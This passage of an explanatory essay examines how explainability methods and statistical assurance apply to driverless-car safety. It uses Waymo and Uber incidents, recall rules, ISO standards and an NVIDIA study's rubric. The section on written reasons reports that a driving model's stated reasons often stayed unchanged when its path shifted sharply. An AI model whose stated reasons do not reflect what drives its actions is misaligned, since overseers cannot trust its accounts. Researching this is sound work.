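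California therefore asked for evidence of what the cars do, rather than an account of what happens inside a network. Waymo may still need such an account to produce the evidence. If its cars now recognise closures but the planner still gives other hazards priority, training on more pictures of cones will not help. An engineer could test whether recognition or priority is at fault by staging the same closure with and without a competing hazard. If the cars enter the closure only when the hazard is present, the planner's priorities are the more likely cause. If they enter it every time, the next step is to look for a signal inside the system that responds to closures.

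NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar, earlier recall of Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The filing refers to features that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. As in Tempe, the explanation concerns the system's design, at a level well above the weights of any network.

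### What the law asks for

US recall filings must follow a federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 573, and the form has separate fields for the defect, its cause, the danger it creates, the chronology and the remedy. Waymo's filing on the construction zones did not mention a filter, a unit or a training image, so the form apparently does not require such detail. The federal government asked for less before a crash or a recall. When the NTSB reported on Tempe, there were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and developers could choose whether to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate these assessments, and that states review applications before allowing tests.

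European law has a more explicit principle of explanation, but its application to driving is less clear. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, as promoting a "right of an explanation", and the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include transparency among seven requirements. They conclude that a driving system should explain its actions intelligibly to the people concerned and support the investigation of accidents. That aim is sensible, but a regulation about personal data fits a person whose loan application a computer rejected better than a pedestrian whom a car failed to recognise.

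The same survey describes three gaps that other researchers found in the development of autonomous systems. There is a semantic gap when designers lack a complete specification, a responsibility gap when nobody can say whether a person or the system caused an accident, and a liability gap when it is unclear who should compensate the injured. Uber's failure to plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk was a semantic gap. No explanation of a network would have filled this gap, but one might have alerted the engineers to it.

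### What the standards ask for

Manufacturers also follow international standards, which give more detail than the law on how to argue that a car is safe. ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as when a sign network works as built but misreads signs in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and treats explainability as relevant to safety.

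Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, read these documents clause by clause, together with AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems. The central idea they take from ISO/PAS 8800 is a causal chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in the AI component, the component makes an error, and the error spreads through the rest of the system. For the sign network, the trigger could be low sun and the weakness a shortage of training images taken in low sun. The network would then label a Stop sign as 60, and the car would drive into the junction. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in such chains.

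On their reading, the standards also call for evidence that the training data are complete and representative, and that the developer monitors the system in use and revises the safety argument in light of new findings. The standards do not prescribe a method of explanation, but ISO/PAS 8800 lists counterfactual analysis and causal Bayesian networks (diagrams of causes with probabilities attached) among the techniques a developer may use.

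Some research projects have tried to build systems around such requirements from the start. ADR Association's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes an EU-funded project of the same name, in which three European research centres planned case studies on cars, trains and space systems. The project aimed to make deep learning traceable from end to end, find new ways to explain whether a prediction can be trusted, and develop strategies for proving correct operation. Whether to trust a prediction is a narrower question than why the network made it, and closer to what a car needs while driving, because a planner could slow down in response to a warning but could not act on a heatmap.

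### A rubric for explanation methods

Priyadershi and colleagues turned the standards into 19 criteria, spread over seven stages from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. They then compared six kinds of explanation method by asking whether each method's type of output could satisfy each criterion, even in principle. For instance, ISO/PAS 8800's chain needs a direction from cause to effect. SHAP produces a list of features ranked by score, which doesn't show that direction even if the ranking is accurate.

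| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from a driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. To compare methods at one stage, the researchers gave two points for each criterion a method satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied, and calculated

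gap = (best causal method's points − best other method's points) / (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria, worth up to 8 points in total. The structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method scored 3, a gap of 62.5 percent of the maximum. The gap was 50 percent for data management and for incident investigation, and causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that causal methods are required at the three stages where they lead by at least 30 percent.

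In practice, however, SHAP was the most common method in a survey they cite of 84 papers on explainable driving. They found no structural causal models at any stage in that survey or in the one by Atakishiyev and colleagues.

### Should "causal" mean what Pearl means by it?

The result depends heavily on how one reads the word "causal". Priyadershi and colleagues adopt the meaning of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things occur together from intervening to change one of them. Suppose a sign network errs on 10 percent of images at dusk and 2 percent at noon, and the car's headlights were on only at dusk. With equal numbers of both kinds of image,

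P(error | headlights on) = 0.10

but if the headlights have no effect, switching them on for every image would give

P(error | do(headlights on)) = 0.06

and switching them off for every image would also give 0.06. The observed error rate makes the headlights look harmful, while the intervention shows that they don't matter.

Pearl's meaning is the right one for finding a remedy, but a safety engineer can also use "cause-and-effect chain" to mean a well-reasoned account of what led to what, like the NTSB's. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Their criteria for hazard identification include a directed chain, a measured effect size and control for confounding (when a common cause, such as dusk, makes two things occur together). These criteria come close to defining a structural causal model, so the model's full score is to be expected.

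They also tested the verdicts by raising or lowering one score at a time by one step, and none of the three verdicts changed. This is a mild test, because someone who read "causal" in the looser engineering sense would change several scores at once.

The comparison also leaves out the evidence that investigators use. The four criteria for incident investigation are whether a method can locate the fault, tell a root cause from a symptom, determine whether the trigger was already known, and support an update of the safety argument. The NTSB did much of this for the path prediction and braking failures in Tempe with logs, design documents and replays. A structural causal model may therefore be the best of the six methods at this stage and still not be necessary.

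### Output type and accuracy

The rubric scores only the type of output, so a causal model with the wrong arrows would still get full marks. Priyadershi and colleagues say so, and their pilot study shows how much this matters. It used 1,996 clips of real driving and one of NVIDIA's vision-language-action models. Each clip had an undisturbed version and 39 versions with added fog, rain, motion blur or noise, a brighter or darker image, or a blocked sensor.

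They first compared the model's driving path with and without each disturbance, and found that all seven had an effect. Then they used an algorithm to learn a causal diagram from the same data. Under their strict statistical threshold, the diagram linked only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise) to a change of path. A looser threshold added fog, but not motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. The researchers attribute the missing links to the statistical test, which worked poorly with small effects and data that were mostly zeros.

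The paper describes the simple comparison as correlational and recommends it only as a screening tool, which understates its value. The comparison used the same clips with and without a deliberately added disturbance. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, so there is no confounding, and engineers who can alter the input this way have less need to infer causes from observational data. The comparison answered the causal question for all seven disturbances, while the highest-scoring method answered it for three.

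A crash investigator has a harder problem, because nobody records which disturbance was present. In a version of this task in the pilot, a program had to identify the disturbance from its effects further along in the system. It was right 30.4 percent of the time, slightly below the 30.8 percent it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer.

SHAP also did poorly, but the test was hardly fair. In one case, the model was approaching a stop signal in an image with altered brightness, and its path deviated by 32 metres. SHAP ranked the brightness change eighth among possible factors. However, SHAP was explaining a separate statistical model of path deviations, which accounted for only about 12 percent of their variation. Any method's ranking of factors in such a weak model would reveal little about the driving system.

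All the researchers work for NVIDIA, and the pilot used the company's data and driving model. They disclose this and say the rubric doesn't depend on any NVIDIA product. The scores don't obviously favour their employer, since the written reasons from NVIDIA's own model failed seven criteria. The researchers also assigned all the scores themselves, which is a more practical concern. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original scores, and promise to downgrade any verdict that the raters dispute.

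### Written reasons

Of the six methods, written reasons are the easiest for a passenger to use. The model in the pilot produces them along with its path, as short fields for the action, the object it concerns and the reason. They can name a cause, such as a pedestrian ahead, whereas a heatmap only highlights an area. Under the rubric, they partly meet the criterion of locating a fault.

The disturbances can also test whether the stated reasons have anything to do with the driving. If a reason describes what produced the path, a large change in the path should usually come with a change in the reason. Priyadershi and colleagues examined the 19,461 disturbed versions in which the path deviated most, roughly the top quarter. At least one written field changed in 48.4 percent of them. In the rest, the written reasons stayed the same despite the large change in path.

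They also cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.99 between the consistency of the written reasons and the safety of the path. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the correlation comes from averages over groups of clips. Such averages can correlate almost perfectly even when the written reason is a poor guide to any one drive. A developer could therefore treat a sudden rise in changed reasons as a sign of trouble across a fleet, but a safety driver who relied on changed reasons as a warning would miss about half of the large deviations.

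A written reason that changes along with the path still may not have caused it, because the same disturbance can affect both separately. To check, an engineer would have to change the reason, leave the image alone and see whether the path changes.

### Assurance without an explanation

A regulator could set all of this aside and ask only how often the car fails. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define the remaining risk as

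residual risk = average of f(x) over all scenarios x, weighted by how often they occur

where f(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. They consider a proof of safety in every scenario out of reach for a system as complex as a driverless car. Instead, they want developers to prove that the residual risk is below an agreed limit, and then to keep lowering the limit. Nobody has to understand the network to do this.

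Serious failures are rare, which makes their rate hard to establish by testing. If a car fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so a developer who has seen no failures in n trials can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. One limit cited for aircraft is one failure in a billion flight hours. Counting each hour as a trial, showing that a car met the same limit would take about three billion hours without a failure. Waymo's 4,488 vehicles, driving day and night, would need about 76 years, and a software update during that time could change the failure rate and weaken the evidence from earlier hours.

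Simulation is much faster, but He and colleagues warn that it can underestimate the risk because the simulated car and traffic differ from the real ones. A proven limit on average risk seems less reliable than a proof for every scenario, although they rate it as no less reliable. The limit is only as good as the developer's knowledge of which scenarios occur and how often, and a road crew can set out cones in a way that appears in no earlier data.

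Statistics work better for more frequent harms. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. California restricted the company anyway, which is compatible with those figures. Suppose one kilometre in 10,000 runs through a construction closure, where the car is a hundred times more dangerous than elsewhere. Its overall risk rises by about 1 percent, too little to notice in the crash figures. To find the problem, a tester has to suspect closures in advance and examine them separately.

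Redundancy reduces the harm from failures that nobody predicted. In the simulation, Volvo's braking system stopped for the woman without any explanation of Uber's labels. But a second system has to be made to work with the first. Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

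Monitoring has a good record on injuries in the Waymo case, where the company reports none from the closures its cars entered in November, but it is slow. Thirteen cars or events preceded the summer update and eleven incidents followed it, and each could be counted only after the mistake had happened on a real road. An explanation can shorten that process if it helps engineers choose which closures to stage next. If the cars had failed to recognise the cones, the useful tests would vary the cones' spacing, lighting and colour. If they had recognised the cones but ranked them too low, the tests would need a second hazard beside the closure.
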